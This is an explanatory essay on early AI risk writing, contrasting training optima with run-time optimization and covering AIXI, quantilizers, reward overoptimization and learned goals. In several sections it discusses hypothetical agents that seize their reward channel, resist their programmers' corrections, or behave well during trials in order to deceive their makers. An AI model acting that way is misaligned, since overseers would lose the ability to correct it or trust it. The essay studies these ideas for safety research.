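# What AI risk writings of 2000–2015 assumed about how strongly AI systems optimize

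## What is the difference between training that reaches an optimum and an agent that optimizes?

Between 2000 and 2015, a few writers argued that advanced artificial intelligence could cause a catastrophe, up to and including human extinction. The best known were Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000 (renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in January 2013); Steve Omohundro, an American computer scientist; and Nick Bostrom, a Swedish philosopher who founded Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute in 2005. They thought a very capable system, even one with no hatred of people, might pursue a goal somewhat different from the one its makers intended, and do so effectively enough that nobody could correct the mistake afterwards. Bostrom's standard example is a system assigned to make paperclips that turns the Earth and its inhabitants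 into a paperclip factory.

Most of the main early texts predate the methods that now dominate AI. Deep learning, the training of large, many-layered neural networks, took off in 2012, according to *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden et al., 2023), a history of the field. Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* appeared in 2001, and Bostrom's paperclip example appeared in a 2003 essay, *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Yudkowsky had a draft of *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* by August 2006, and Oxford University Press published it in 2008 in the volume *Global Catastrophic Risks*. Omohundro wrote *The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence* in 2007 and published *The Basic AI Drives* in February 2008. Yudkowsky's blog posts *Optimization* and *Measuring Optimization Power* date from September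 and October 2008. Omohundro's *Rational Artificial Intelligence for the Greater Good* and Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* appeared in 2012, and Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* in 2014. Later writers, such as the AI researcher Richard Ngo, restated the classic theses as claims about training.

"Optimize" can describe what a training process does to a system or what the finished system does when it acts, and a writer can make a strong claim about one while claiming almost nothing about the other. Critics who came to these texts after 2012 often object that the arguments assume training finds the best possible solution to its objective, which real training doesn't do. That objection applies only to claims about the training process.

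### Training and its objective

Training is a way of making a program without writing out its rules. Engineers set up a system whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers, choose a score, and run a procedure that repeatedly nudges the numbers in whichever direction improves the score on a set of examples or trials. Depending on the method, people call this score, the training objective, error, loss, fitness or reward. For error and loss, lower is better. The global optimum of training is the system that scores best among all those the process could produce.

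Training by small adjustments doesn't always find the best solution. The textbook chapter *Optimization and Deep Learning* illustrates this with a plot of x·cos(πx) from x = −1 to x = 2. The curve has a shallow dip near x = −0.3, with a value of about −0.18, and a much deeper one near x = 1.1, with a value of about −1.05. A procedure that starts at −0.5 and only moves downhill stops in the shallow dip, a local minimum, and never reaches the global minimum. Training a neural network has the same problem in millions of dimensions. Practitioners mostly aren't troubled by this. According to the chapter, "it is not really necessary to find the best solution" because approximate ones are still very useful.

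Critics have a point about AI risk arguments that depend on training reaching the global optimum, because engineers neither achieve this nor expect to.

### The finished agent

A trained system may or may not do any searching of its own. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with a bottle cap. The cap keeps water in the bottle because a person searched through possible tools for one that would, but the cap itself doesn't search. Most networks that sort photographs are similar. Training optimized them heavily, but they just map a picture to a label. A chess program, by contrast, searches at each turn. It generates possible moves and replies, scores the positions they lead to, and plays the move that comes out best. This search, which the finished system carries out while acting, is run-time optimization.

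An agent that optimizes at run time needs a goal. A final goal is one the agent pursues for its own sake, not as a means to something else. In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a March 2008 talk, Omohundro made goals precise by borrowing the utility function from economics. This function gives each outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. When outcomes are uncertain, the agent multiplies each number by its probability and adds the results to get an expected value. Suppose one delivery route is worth 80 for certain, and another is worth 100 with probability 0.7 and 20 with probability 0.3. The second has an expected value of 70 + 6 = 76, so an agent that maximizes expected value takes the first.

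A perfect optimizer is an agent that by definition always makes that choice correctly, over every action open to it, whatever the computing cost. A strong optimizer only finds far better plans than humans do. The chess computer Deep Blue lost a game to Garry Kasparov on its way to beating him in their 1997 match, so it was strong at chess without being perfect. Yudkowsky separated the two ideas in *Optimization* with a Toyota Corolla. Some arrangements of the same atoms would make a faster, safer or thriftier car, so the Corolla isn't optimal. Yet almost every arrangement of those atoms isn't a car at all, and its designers still had to hit a minuscule target. (He proposed measuring such feats in bits, by how rarely a random pick would do as well.)

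This part of the theory had little to do with training, as Omohundro's talk shows. He defined an intelligent system as one that takes the actions most likely to accomplish its goal, and said he didn't care whether its builders had used neural nets, theorem provers or genetic algorithms.

Later writers made roughly the same distinction in other terms. In *Selection vs Control* (2019), Abram Demski contrasted selection, which tries many candidates and keeps one, with control, which has only one attempt at acting in the world, as a heat-seeking missile does. A chess program is a controller that uses selection internally. In Conjecture's *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*, Beren Millidge contrasted direct optimizers, which work out an answer when given a problem, with amortised ones, which learn a mapping from problems to answers beforehand. He classed Yudkowsky's picture of AI as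 direct optimization.

### Four claims that sound alike

With these terms in place, the statement that an AI "optimizes powerfully" can mean at least four things:

- Training reaches its global optimum.
- Training searches hard enough to find some solution its designers did not intend.
- The finished agent is a perfect optimizer.
- The finished agent is a strong optimizer.

Training that reaches its global optimum does not necessarily produce an unintended result. Hubinger and colleagues imagined an agent that learns to find its way through mazes, with a reward of 1 for reaching a door, where every door in training happens to be red. An agent that heads for doors gets the top score, and so does an agent that heads for anything red, so training that reaches the optimum could produce either. Training can also produce an unintended solution without reaching the optimum. An agent that heads for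 anything red but gets lost in one maze out of twenty falls short of the top score, and it will still walk past a blue door to reach a red box.

Even if training produces the red-seeker, the agent need not optimize perfectly, or at all. In simple mazes, it could find red by a reflex that turns it towards the reddest part of its view, without making plans or comparing outcomes. The designers would have a faulty product, but not one like the paperclip machine.

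Perfect optimization doesn't guarantee strong optimization. A program that plays noughts and crosses perfectly still draws with any careful adult, because the game leaves no room to do better. An agent that always picks the action it judges best may also do worse than a person who knows more about the world. Strong but imperfect optimization matters more for AI risk. Nobody can build a perfect optimizer for the real world because the calculation is too large, which is a problem for arguments that need a perfect optimizer but not for those that need only a strong one.

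### A delivery program with a flawed estimate

Reaching an optimum in training is different from searching for one at run time. Suppose a courier firm wants a program to choose its delivery schedules. Its engineers have 100 past schedules, each with a customer satisfaction score from 0 to 100, and they train a network to estimate satisfaction from features of a schedule such as waiting time and time lost in traffic. If the network matches all 100 scores, it has reached the global optimum of its training objective.

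The program then receives a list of possible schedules and picks the one with the highest estimate. From ten ordinary schedules, it picks one with an estimate of 90 and a true value of 88. Next the firm gives it a million schedules, including some that deliver parcels at three in the morning, when the roads are empty and no van is ever late. None of the 100 past schedules looked like that, so the network extrapolates from short waits and clear roads. It gives one of the night schedules an estimate of 100, though that schedule's true value is 5.

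This happened because the list was long. If one possible schedule in 100,000 is of the bad kind, the chance that ten random schedules include a bad one is about 1 in 10,000. A million random schedules include about ten bad ones on average, and the chance that they include none is roughly 1 in 22,000.

Suppose instead that the engineers had stopped training early, with a network that matches 95 of the 100 scores and misses five by a few points. The night schedules lie outside the data either way, and the network's estimate for them may well still be 100. It might happen to be 60, but a network that fits the data perfectly could also give 60. A result in the textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) makes this precise. If a network has room to fit more points than the training data contain, then for any unseen point and any number, some setting of the network's parameters fits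 all the data perfectly and outputs that number at the unseen point.

Trained networks can also reach the same optimum and behave differently. In simulations in *Generalization Performance of Empirical Risk Minimization on Over-parameterized Deep ReLU Nets* (2021), which used different initial settings and learning rates, some runs that reached zero training error did well on new data, while others did far worse. Alexander D'Amour and colleagues pointed out in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) that, in practical machine learning, one set-up admits many near-optimal systems that behave differently once conditions change.

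An estimate of quality that also rewards a spurious feature can look accurate. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a small example in which a generator produces two reasonable answers 49% of the time each and a bad one 2% of the time. The score combines true quality (weight 0.6) with a spurious feature (weight 0.4). Score and quality go together across ordinary output, but the bad answer has the highest score, so a program that draws 100 answers and keeps the top scorer ends up with the bad one about 87% of the time.

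Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect in language models. They let one large, fixed model stand in for human judges, so that they could look up the "true" score of any answer cheaply, and trained smaller models to predict its preferences. Then they drew n answers from a language model, kept the one that a small model rated highest, and looked up its true score. As n grew, the true score first rose and then fell. It followed the curve

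R(d) = d(α − βd),

where α and β are constants that depend on the small model, and d is a measure of how far the choice has moved from a random draw. For a list of n answers, d² = log n − (n − 1)/n. The curve peaks at d = α/2β, and at d = α/β the selected answer is no better than one drawn at random. A list of ten gives a d of about 1.2, a list of a million about 3.6. They settled on the formula with lists of up to 1,000 answers, and it went on to predict the results for lists of up to 60,000. The decline was smooth, so the drop from 88 to 5 in the delivery story is a dramatized version.

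Gao and colleagues also ran a test close to the 95-versus-100 comparison. Training a small model for four passes over the same comparisons instead of one did not change the true score, but one pass over four times as many comparisons improved it substantially. So training does affect how this goes wrong, but more through what the examples cover than how tightly the model fits them.

Gao and colleagues got the same rise and fall when they dropped the list and instead trained the language model against the learned score with reinforcement learning, a method that adjusts a system according to the reward its behaviour earns. There the hard search takes place in training, and the finished model produces the answers it has learned to produce. How hard training searches can therefore matter a great deal, which complicates how to read later critics. It still doesn't matter whether training reaches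 the optimum, because the true score can start to fall while the learned score is still climbing. This pattern is now familiar enough that the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) charts it.

### Two checks

The delivery story suggests two checks to run on any argument from the period:

(a) Does the argument survive if training stops well short of its optimum?

(b) Does it survive if the finished agent searches only weakly?

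The delivery story passes (a), since a network that matches 95 scores can send out vans at three in the morning as easily as one that matches 100. It fails (b), because the customers are fine if the system has only ten schedules to choose from. The opposite can happen with a warning that a trained system will cheat because the highest-scoring system cheats and scores a few points more than the best honest one. Training that stops early may never find the cheating system, so this warning fails (a). It passes (b) if the cheating is a simple habit that takes no planning. The objection that real training misses its optimum is a good reply to this warning but doesn't affect the delivery story.

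Failing (b) is a less serious problem if the author has said that the argument concerns capable agents. Yudkowsky did so in *Optimization*, where he wrote that an AI with only a very weak ability to steer the future towards what it prefers could do humanity neither much good nor much harm. A critic who thinks future systems will search weakly is disputing a premise Yudkowsky stated openly, and needs evidence about what finished systems can do. Showing that training falls short of an optimum is not enough by itself.

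## Which texts assumed a perfect optimizer, and which only a strong one?

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) warned that the term "Artificial Intelligence" was misleading and that "Really Powerful Optimization Process" would be more accurate. He proposed an AI that would act on what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and had matured further in one another's company. He didn't formally define "Really Powerful Optimization Process", but power comes in degrees, and nothing in the essay requires the process to find the best possible outcome. He guessed that this AI should satisfice, or settle for a good enough solution, because he wanted it to give civilization emergency first aid and leave people to decide their own futures.

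He was already measuring influence in bits. If the first attempt at working out humanity's wishes failed, he would allow the programmers about three tries, which he equated to 1.6 bits of influence over the future (log₂ 3 ≈ 1.6). If they looked through sixteen candidates for a good one, which is 4 bits, he thought they needed to rethink their whole strategy.

### Optimization measured in bits

Yudkowsky made this into a general measure in *Optimization* and *Measuring Optimization Power*. It needs a ranking of outcomes, from the ones the process prefers most to the ones it prefers least, and a way of counting them. Count the outcomes that rank at least as high as the one the process reached, divide by the number of possible outcomes, and take the negative logarithm to base 2:

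optimization power = −log₂ (share of outcomes at least as good as the one reached)

If 1 in 1,048,576 outcomes is at least as good as the one a process reached, the share is 2⁻²⁰ and the process has exerted 20 bits of optimization. *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, a 2023 review of such measures, gives a smaller example in which a process reaches the second-best of eight outcomes. Two of the eight are at least that good, so the share is 1/4 and the score is 2 bits. Reaching the best outcome would have scored 3 bits.

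The formula doesn't require a process to reach the best outcome. Suppose there are 1,048,576,000 possible outcomes and a process reaches the thousandth best. The share of outcomes at least as good is again 1 in 1,048,576, so the process scores 20 bits, although 999 outcomes are better. Judged by its own estimates, the courier firm's delivery program exerts about 3.3 bits when it takes the top schedule from a list of ten and about 20 when it takes the top one from a million. The trouble started somewhere between those two scores, and the program never had to find the best possible schedule.

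Yudkowsky also wrote in *Measuring Optimization Power* that, for the vast majority of real problems, no planner can maximize expected utility and nobody can calculate exact optimization power. He treated both as gold standards for judging practical methods.

Yudkowsky distinguished intelligence from raw optimization power. In *Optimization*, he wrote that intelligence is efficient optimization, so optimization power should be divided by the resources used. Evolution is stupid by this measure, since human engineers need far less time and material. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) also required breadth. Bees build hives and beavers build dams, but a human engineer can look at both and design a dam with a honeycomb structure. A more intelligent mind therefore hits narrower targets, with less computation, in more kinds of problem. This definition compares minds with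 one another and sets no maximum.

One defect of the measure is that it uses only a ranking, so the second-best of three outcomes gets the same score whether it is nearly as good as the best or barely better than the worst. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* tries using utilities instead of ranks, but anyone can make that score as low as they like by adding an imaginary, terrible outcome with zero probability. One reader commented that the score depends on what would have happened by default, which is hard to specify. Getting a taco, for example, is easier in Berkeley than in a desert. Under Yudkowsky's post, the economist Robin Hanson asked how optimization power differs from wealth, which also lets people achieve unlikely goals.

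These are good reasons to distrust any particular number of bits, but they give no reason to think Yudkowsky expected AI to find the optimum.

### AIXI, which is optimal by definition

Other researchers did define their agents as perfect. The best-known example is AIXI, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter developed in the early 2000s and set out in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*. AIXI acts in cycles. In cycle k it takes an action aₖ, and the environment returns an observation oₖ and a reward rₖ, which is a number. This goes on until a final cycle m. AIXI chooses its action by this rule, in which the square brackets show what each "max" or sum ranges over:

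aₖ = arg max [aₖ] Σ [oₖrₖ] … max [aₘ] Σ [oₘrₘ] (rₖ + … + rₘ) · Σ [q : U(q, a₁…aₘ) = o₁r₁…oₘrₘ] 2^(−ℓ(q))

The rule is easiest to read from the right:

- U is a universal computer, one that can run any program. Each program q is a guess about how the world works. The last sum covers every program that, given the agent's actions, would output exactly this sequence of observations and rewards.
- ℓ(q) is the length of the program in bits. A 10-bit program has weight 1/1,024 and a 20-bit program 1/1,048,576, so simple guesses count for far more than complicated ones.
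- (rₖ + … + rₘ) is the total reward from now until the end.
- The alternating sums and maxes look ahead. Each sum averages over what the world might do next, and each max assumes that the agent will then pick its best reply. "Arg max" returns the action that starts the best plan.

Suppose one cycle remains and only two programs fit everything AIXI has seen, one 10 bits long and the other 12. AIXI gives the shorter program four times the weight of the longer one, so their normalized weights are 0.8 and 0.2. Action A earns a reward of 1 if the shorter program is right and 0 otherwise. Action B earns 0.5 if the shorter program is right and 1 otherwise. A's expected reward is 0.8 and B's is 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6, so AIXI takes A. If an earlier observation had contradicted the shorter program, AIXI would have excluded it and taken B.

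AIXI learns only by discarding guesses that turn out to be wrong. It has no adjustable parameters and no training run that could stop early. "Optimal" describes how it chooses actions, so the objection that real training falls short of its optimum does not apply to it.

Hutter proved that no other agent does at least as well as AIXI in every environment he considered and better in some. But nobody can run AIXI, because no computer can work out which of all possible programs would reproduce a given history. Hutter therefore defined a limited version, AIXItl, which considers only programs up to length l and runs each for at most t steps per cycle. Its computing time is on the order of t·2^l, which is about 10³⁰ times t when l is only 100 bits.

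Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, worked with Hutter to turn the same idea into a definition of intelligence in *Universal Intelligence* (2007):

Υ(π) = Σ [μ] 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

Here π is an agent and μ ranges over all computable environments. V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in μ, which is at most 1, and K(μ) is the length of the shortest program that describes μ. An agent scores well by doing well in many environments, especially simple ones. AIXI gets the highest possible score because its rule maximizes this weighted sum. Every other agent gets a score too, so the scale is graded like Yudkowsky's, but with a perfect optimizer at the top.

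The scale is hard to use because its values are only "asymptotically computable" (Legg and Veness, 2011, *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*), meaning that a computer can get closer and closer to them without ever finishing. The values also depend on assumptions about the world. Hibbard (2008) showed that the measure is biased unless one restricts the choice of universal computer, since a program that is short on one machine can be long on another. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports tying intelligence to good decisions in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor, the preference for simple hypotheses, on which the measure's weights rest. AIXI is therefore perfect relative to its starting assumptions, and if those fit the actual world badly, it may do worse there than an agent with a lower score.

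### Agents that seize their own reward

AIXI receives its reward through a channel that it could take control of in a realistic world. In 2004, Yudkowsky imagined an AI that is built to care about a reward button and fills the solar system with ever-larger stored numbers representing its total reward. Two papers at a 2011 conference studied the problem formally.

In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau gave AIXI-like agents a "delusion box", a device that lets an agent rewrite its inputs before it receives them. They argued that an agent that maximizes reward would use the box to feed itself the maximum reward, one that pursues a goal defined by its inputs would use it to show itself the goal achieved, and one that tries to predict its inputs would use it to make them trivially predictable. Only an agent that seeks knowledge would have no use for the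 box, because inputs it wrote itself would teach it nothing about the world.

Daniel Dewey's *Learning What to Value* argued that a reinforcement learner's goal is the reward itself, whatever its designers hoped to teach with it. Dewey proposed an agent that judges possible futures by a utility function instead of a reward signal. *Embedded Agency* (2019) explains the difference with a reward button. AIXI would use its intelligence to take control of the button, because that yields more reward than working out what the person holding it wants. Dewey's agent would rate the plan to seize the button poorly, because it judges the plan by its current utility function.

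*Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) states Dewey's kind of agent compactly. It takes the action a with the highest value of

V(a) = Σ [s] B(s | a) · u(s)

where B(s | a) is the agent's probability that action a leads to state s, and u(s) is the utility of that state. No reward appears in the formula, so the agent gains nothing by faking one. A chess agent of this kind tries to reach a winning position on the board, whereas one that maximizes reward tries to make its sensors report the maximum.

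The remaining problem is where u comes from. Dewey suggested that the agent could learn it over time, starting from probabilities that humans specify. *Embedded Agency* points out that an agent learning from people might drug them to make its job easier.

Bill Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) proposed that an agent should first infer a model of its environment and then compute utility from the model. A delusion box corrupts the agent's evidence without improving the world the model describes, so the agent has no reason to use it. His book *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2015, first posted in 2014) defended this approach and added that AI systems should learn human values statistically, because people can't adequately write them down as rules. The book also has a chapter on agents that have limited computing resources and are part of the world they act on.

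The book's opening story requires far less than a perfect optimizer. A company's AI has a model of society too complex for any person to follow, and the company's chief executive tells it to maximize profits. The AI will do harm if it can calculate a way to avoid legal consequences that would lower profits.

Ring, Orseau, Dewey and Hibbard all asked which plan an agent of a given kind would rate highest. None of them showed that training with rewards produces such an agent. Their conclusion that a reward maximizer would take over its reward channel also requires a weaker optimizer than their definitions assume. Suppose an agent has 100 cycles left and can earn 0.7 per cycle by doing its task, for a total of 70. It could instead spend 10 cycles earning nothing while it takes over the reward channel, then collect 1 per cycle for a total of 90. A reward maximizer that compares only these two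 plans, and predicts both correctly, takes over the channel. It has to think of the takeover plan, foresee the result and be able to carry it out, but it doesn't have to consider every computable world.

### Why MIRI studied agents nobody could build

At the end of 2014, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) set out a technical research agenda by Nate Soares and Benya Fallenstein. Much of the work it proposed concerned ideal agents with unlimited computing power. Soares explained why in a 2015 post, *MIRI's Approach*, arguing that if you can't say how to solve a problem even with unlimited computing power, you don't yet understand the problem.

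MIRI compared AI safety to computer chess. In 1950 the mathematician Claude Shannon described a procedure that would play perfectly if a computer could follow every line of play to the end. No computer can, but programmers now knew what they were approximating, and in 1997 Deep Blue beat Kasparov. MIRI thought AI safety had not yet reached the stage chess reached in 1950, since nobody could describe an AI that reliably does what its makers intend, even one too slow to run.

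That defends ideal agents as a research method, but a claim that real systems will resemble them needs a further argument. Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) offered one in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*. They modelled a universe as a set of regions. An agent can act in each region, some actions use up resources and others produce them, and a utility function scores the final state. By definition, the agent "simply takes the best possible strategy".

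They then proved a theorem about a region whose state the agent doesn't care about. If the agent could extract resources there without permanently losing any, and those resources would let it do better elsewhere than it otherwise could, then every optimal strategy extracts resources from that region. This is because adding the extraction to any strategy that leaves the region alone gives a higher score.

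*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* gives a toy example called the "Bit Universe", in which each region is a row of bits. The agent can burn a bit, which destroys it and yields one unit of energy, or spend one unit to flip a bit. It wants as many 1s as possible in the regions it cares about. Humans live in region h, which the agent doesn't care about. As long as the other regions contain at least as many 0s as h has bits, every optimal strategy burns all the bits in h, or all but one.

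Benson-Tilsen and Soares wrote that literal maximization of expected utility is intractable in any realistic environment, and that their result may have little bearing on which strategies a limited algorithm will find. They still expected a sufficiently powerful system that approximates maximization to strip the same region "if it could figure out how to do so".

### Are results about perfect optimizers irrelevant?

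In 2020 two AI safety researchers, Richard Ngo and Rohin Shah, argued about this in the comments on James Fodor's *Critical review of 'The Precipice'* (2020), an essay about a book on threats to humanity's survival. Shah adapted an argument from Stuart Russell's book *Human Compatible*. AI researchers aim to build systems that optimize a given objective, and the optimal way to meet most objectives includes steps such as gaining resources. Shah concluded that if the field achieved this aim, the result would very likely be human extinction. He added that a perfect optimizer trained on such an objective would almost certainly cause a catastrophe. He wanted a better argument for safety than that real optimizers are imperfect, especially since they will presumably improve.

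Ngo agreed that perfect optimizers are pathological, but thought that nobody would train anything "within light-years of perfect optimisation". He compared the argument to a warning against building bigger bombs because a big enough one would collapse into a black hole, which may be true but isn't how bombs hurt people. He also said that Yudkowsky's arguments about utility maximization rested on theoretical claims that were literally true but in practice irrelevant or vacuous.

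Shah replied that he would stand by all his claims if "perfect" were replaced with "significantly-better-than-human". He also said that if he knew a bomb of some size would destroy the Earth, but not what size, he would count that as a good reason to stop building bigger ones.

Ngo answered that training already optimizes better than humans do, because no person can look at a task and write down a neural network that performs it. Even if training became many times better, he said, it would not turn a system that learns to label small pictures into a malicious superintelligence, because nothing in the task pushes it that way. Shah explained that by "optimization" he had meant something closer to intelligence, namely how capable a system is at pursuing goals. So Ngo had been talking about the training process, while Shah had been talking about the finished agent.

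Ngo is right about training. If a system could search without limit over everything it could do, the optimum of a picture-labelling objective might involve tampering with the record of the system's score. But we can't infer anything from that optimum about the network engineers actually get. The black-hole comparison fits this case because the danger appears only at a limit that training never approaches.

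The comparison fits the Bit Universe badly. Suppose region h has 100 bits and the agent cares about one other region, whose 100 bits all start at 0. If it burns all of h, it has enough energy to flip all 100 bits in its own region, and it scores 100. If it leaves h alone, it must burn half of its own region to flip the other half, and it scores 50. It loses one point for every two bits it spares in h, so an agent that scores 95 has burned at least 90 of the 100 bits there. The harm grows steadily as the agent improves and is almost complete well before the agent is perfect.

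This answers the objection that the model works only at the limit, but it doesn't show that a real system would do anything similar. In the model, the agent has a complete list of workable strategies, and the inhabitants of h cannot resist. A real system would have to discover how to exploit the region and then succeed at it.

Adding random errors to a dangerous ideal doesn't make it safe, because random errors don't tend to favour human interests. But a system can be safe because it is weak. The delivery program did no harm with a list of ten schedules, and an agent in the Bit Universe that never learns to draw energy from h leaves h alone. So the version of Shah's position worth defending is the one about "significantly-better-than-human" agents. It needs evidence about what finished systems can find and do, which no theorem about AIXI provides.

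Ngo's remark about Yudkowsky was about the claim that capable agents will behave like utility maximizers. It doesn't apply to the measure of optimization in bits, which gives a score to any process that does better than chance.

### Quantilizers, which make strength a setting

If AI systems can differ in how strongly they optimize, a designer can try to choose that strength. Benson-Tilsen and Soares listed this as one of two ways to avoid the danger in their model, along with giving the agent the right goals. They traced the idea to Herbert Simon, who suggested in 1956 that an agent could carry out any plan that passes a threshold. Yudkowsky had recommended this approach, called satisficing, in 2004. Benson-Tilsen and Soares doubted that it would be safe, because one sure way to pass a threshold is to build a powerful maximizer to do it.

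Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at MIRI, proposed a version with a guarantee in *Quantilizers: A Safer Alternative to Maximizers for Limited Optimization*, which she circulated in late 2015 and published in 2016. A quantilizer needs a utility function, a number q between 0 and 1, and a base distribution, which is a way of drawing actions at random that people already consider fairly safe, such as imitating a human. It ranks the actions by expected utility, keeps the top fraction q of the base distribution, and draws one of the remaining actions at random in proportion to their original probabilities. It copies the base distribution when q = 1, and as q approaches 0 it becomes a maximizer over the actions that the base distribution might produce.

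The guarantee follows from the definition. Throwing away everything outside the top share q and scaling up the rest makes each remaining action at most 1/q times as likely as before. So for any kind of cost that is never negative:

expected cost of the quantilizer ≤ expected cost of the base distribution ÷ q

With q = 0.01 and a base cost of 0.001, the quantilizer's expected cost is at most 0.001 ÷ 0.01 = 0.1. The designers don't need to know what the cost is, so the bound also covers harms that nobody thought to put in the utility function. For example, the quantilizer is at most 100 times as likely to build a maximizer as it would be if it sampled from the base distribution. Taylor showed that no other way of choosing actions achieves higher expected utility under the same guarantee.

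Suppose the courier firm used a quantilizer with q = 0.01, and that the one schedule in 100,000 that sends vans out at three in the morning always gets a top estimate. The quantilizer would choose at random from the best-looking 1,000 of every 100,000 schedules. One of those is bad, so it would send vans out at three in the morning once in 1,000 choices. The program that took the top schedule from a list of a million did so almost every time.

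The setting q can be converted into Yudkowsky's unit, bits, applied to actions instead of outcomes. An action from the top 1% of the base distribution represents at least log₂ 100, or about 6.6, bits. Halving q adds one bit to this minimum and doubles the ceiling on expected cost.

That trade-off limits what the method can do. If the cost is human extinction, scored as 1, a ceiling of 0.1 on the expected cost allows a 10% chance of it. With the same base cost of 0.001, the designers could lower the ceiling to 0.002 only by setting q to 0.5, which guarantees a single bit of optimization.

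## Did the early argument about trained goals need training to reach an optimum?

The results about ideal agents take the agent's goal as given. In practice, somebody has to give the agent its goal, and one way is to train it from examples. In section 6.2 of *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, Yudkowsky argued that a goal learned this way can look right while the AI is weak and turn out disastrously wrong once it is powerful. The network in his leading example fits its training data perfectly, but the argument works just as well if training is mediocre.

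### A machine that loves people

Yudkowsky was criticizing a proposal by Bill Hibbard. In *Super-intelligent Machines*, Hibbard (2001) rejected fixed laws like those Isaac Asimov wrote for his fictional robots, because laws are ambiguous and he worried about "a super-intelligent lawyer looking for loopholes". He preferred to give machines emotions, chiefly love for all humans. Engineers would first build "relatively simple machines" that learn to recognize happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language. They would then hard-wire what those machines had learned into far more intelligent machines, as the values that reinforce the more intelligent machines' behaviour.

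Hibbard saw some of the dangers and warned against reducing the values to a single number such as average happiness, because that might reward a machine for causing the deaths of unhappy people. He also wanted machines to value predictions of people's future happiness, health and wealth.

In an earlier exchange, Yudkowsky called Hibbard's reinforcement design "invariably fatal" in May 2003, and Hibbard (2003) answered that prohibiting reinforcement learning would ensure safety by eliminating intelligence.

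### The tank classifier

Yudkowsky's objection began with a story about the US Army wanting a neural network that could spot camouflaged tanks. Researchers took 100 photographs of tanks among trees and 100 of trees alone, then trained a network on 50 of each until it classified them all correctly. It also classified the remaining 100 correctly, but when the Pentagon ran its own tests, the network did no better than chance. All the tank photographs had been taken on cloudy days and all the others on sunny days, so the network had learned to recognize the weather.

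The researchers took care to test the network on spare photographs. A network that had only memorized the first 100 photographs would have had to guess at the rest, with about a 1 in 10³⁰ chance of getting all 100 right. The network's success therefore showed that it had learned a real pattern. But that pattern could have been the clouds rather than the tanks, because the two were linked in the spare photographs just as they were in the training photographs.

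The tank story probably never happened. Yudkowsky wrote in a footnote that it may be apocryphal and that he could not find a first-hand report. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* collects versions going back to 1992, which disagree about almost everything, including whose tanks they were and whether the network had learned to detect clouds, shadows or how the film was developed. The story most likely began at a talk in the early 1960s, when the computer scientist Edward Fredkin suggested from the audience that a network was only telling a bright picture from a dim one, which nobody seems to have confirmed.

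The story is therefore not evidence that networks often fail this way. Yudkowsky used it to illustrate a real ambiguity, which D'Amour and colleagues described in practical machine learning in 2020.

### From tanks to tiny faces

Yudkowsky's lesson from the story was that more than one rule can fit the same data. In his August 2008 blog post *Magical Categories*, he worked out how many. A very small image shows how the calculation works. A black-and-white image two pixels wide and two pixels high can take 16 forms. A rule for sorting images into smiles and non-smiles must classify each of the 16, so there are 2¹⁶ = 65,536 possible rules. If people label ten of the images, six remain unlabeled, and 2⁶ = 64 rules agree with every label. For any one of those six images, half of the 64 rules classify it as a smile.

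All 64 rules score perfectly, so each is a global optimum of training. Yudkowsky's example uses images of 256 by 256 pixels, for which there are 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ possible images and 2^(2⁶⁵⁵³⁶) rules.

The learner's inductive bias, its built-in tendency to favor some rules over others, determines which of the fitting rules it learns. That bias may not match what its makers intended, but the number of fitting rules doesn't show a mismatch, because the learner doesn't choose among them at random.

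Yudkowsky then imagined an AI that has such a rule as its goal. While it is less intelligent than its makers, it can produce smiles only by doing tasks that please people. Once it has superhuman intelligence and its own molecular factories, it can make things that nobody included in the examples. He asked whether it would then tile the galaxy with tiny molecular smiley faces.

Suppose an AI's learned rule for counting smiles is right about every human face but also counts a face-shaped cluster of molecules as a smile. While the AI is weak and can cheer up only 1,000 people, it scores 1,000 with or without the flaw. If it then learns to build with molecules, its goal stays the same, but it gains the option of making 10²⁰ tiny faces, which is worth 10²⁰ under the learned rule and nothing under the rule its makers wanted.

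Yudkowsky thought it would then be too late for a correction. During development the programmers can rewrite the AI without its consent, but a superhuman AI could resist and would probably win. This step assumes that the AI gains power quickly, since makers who watched it happen slowly might notice early mistakes and fix the rule. In the chapter's next section he argued that it could happen very fast, and compared self-improving AI to the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in 1942. If each self-improvement triggers 0.9994 further ones on average, a single improvement leads to about 1,700 and the process dies out. If it triggers 1.0006, nothing in the process stops it. The arithmetic is correct, but he supported the idea that AI improves like a chain reaction mostly with analogies.

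One reader of *Magical Categories* thought the trial period would be even less informative than Yudkowsky suggested, because an AI that wants as many smiles as possible, and can foresee making them in bulk, would gain little from its programmers' smiles and a great deal from their trust. It would therefore behave well mainly to deceive them.

### What if training had stopped early?

The network in the story had reached the global optimum, 100 out of 100. Suppose the researchers had stopped at 95, with a network that still went by the weather and missed five tanks photographed in a bright spell. The Pentagon would have been just as disappointed. A network that did look for tanks, but missed five that were well hidden, would also have scored 95. Both kinds of network can score 95, just as both can score 100, so the training score doesn't show which kind the researchers have. The argument therefore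 passes check (a), because it still holds if training stops well short of its optimum.
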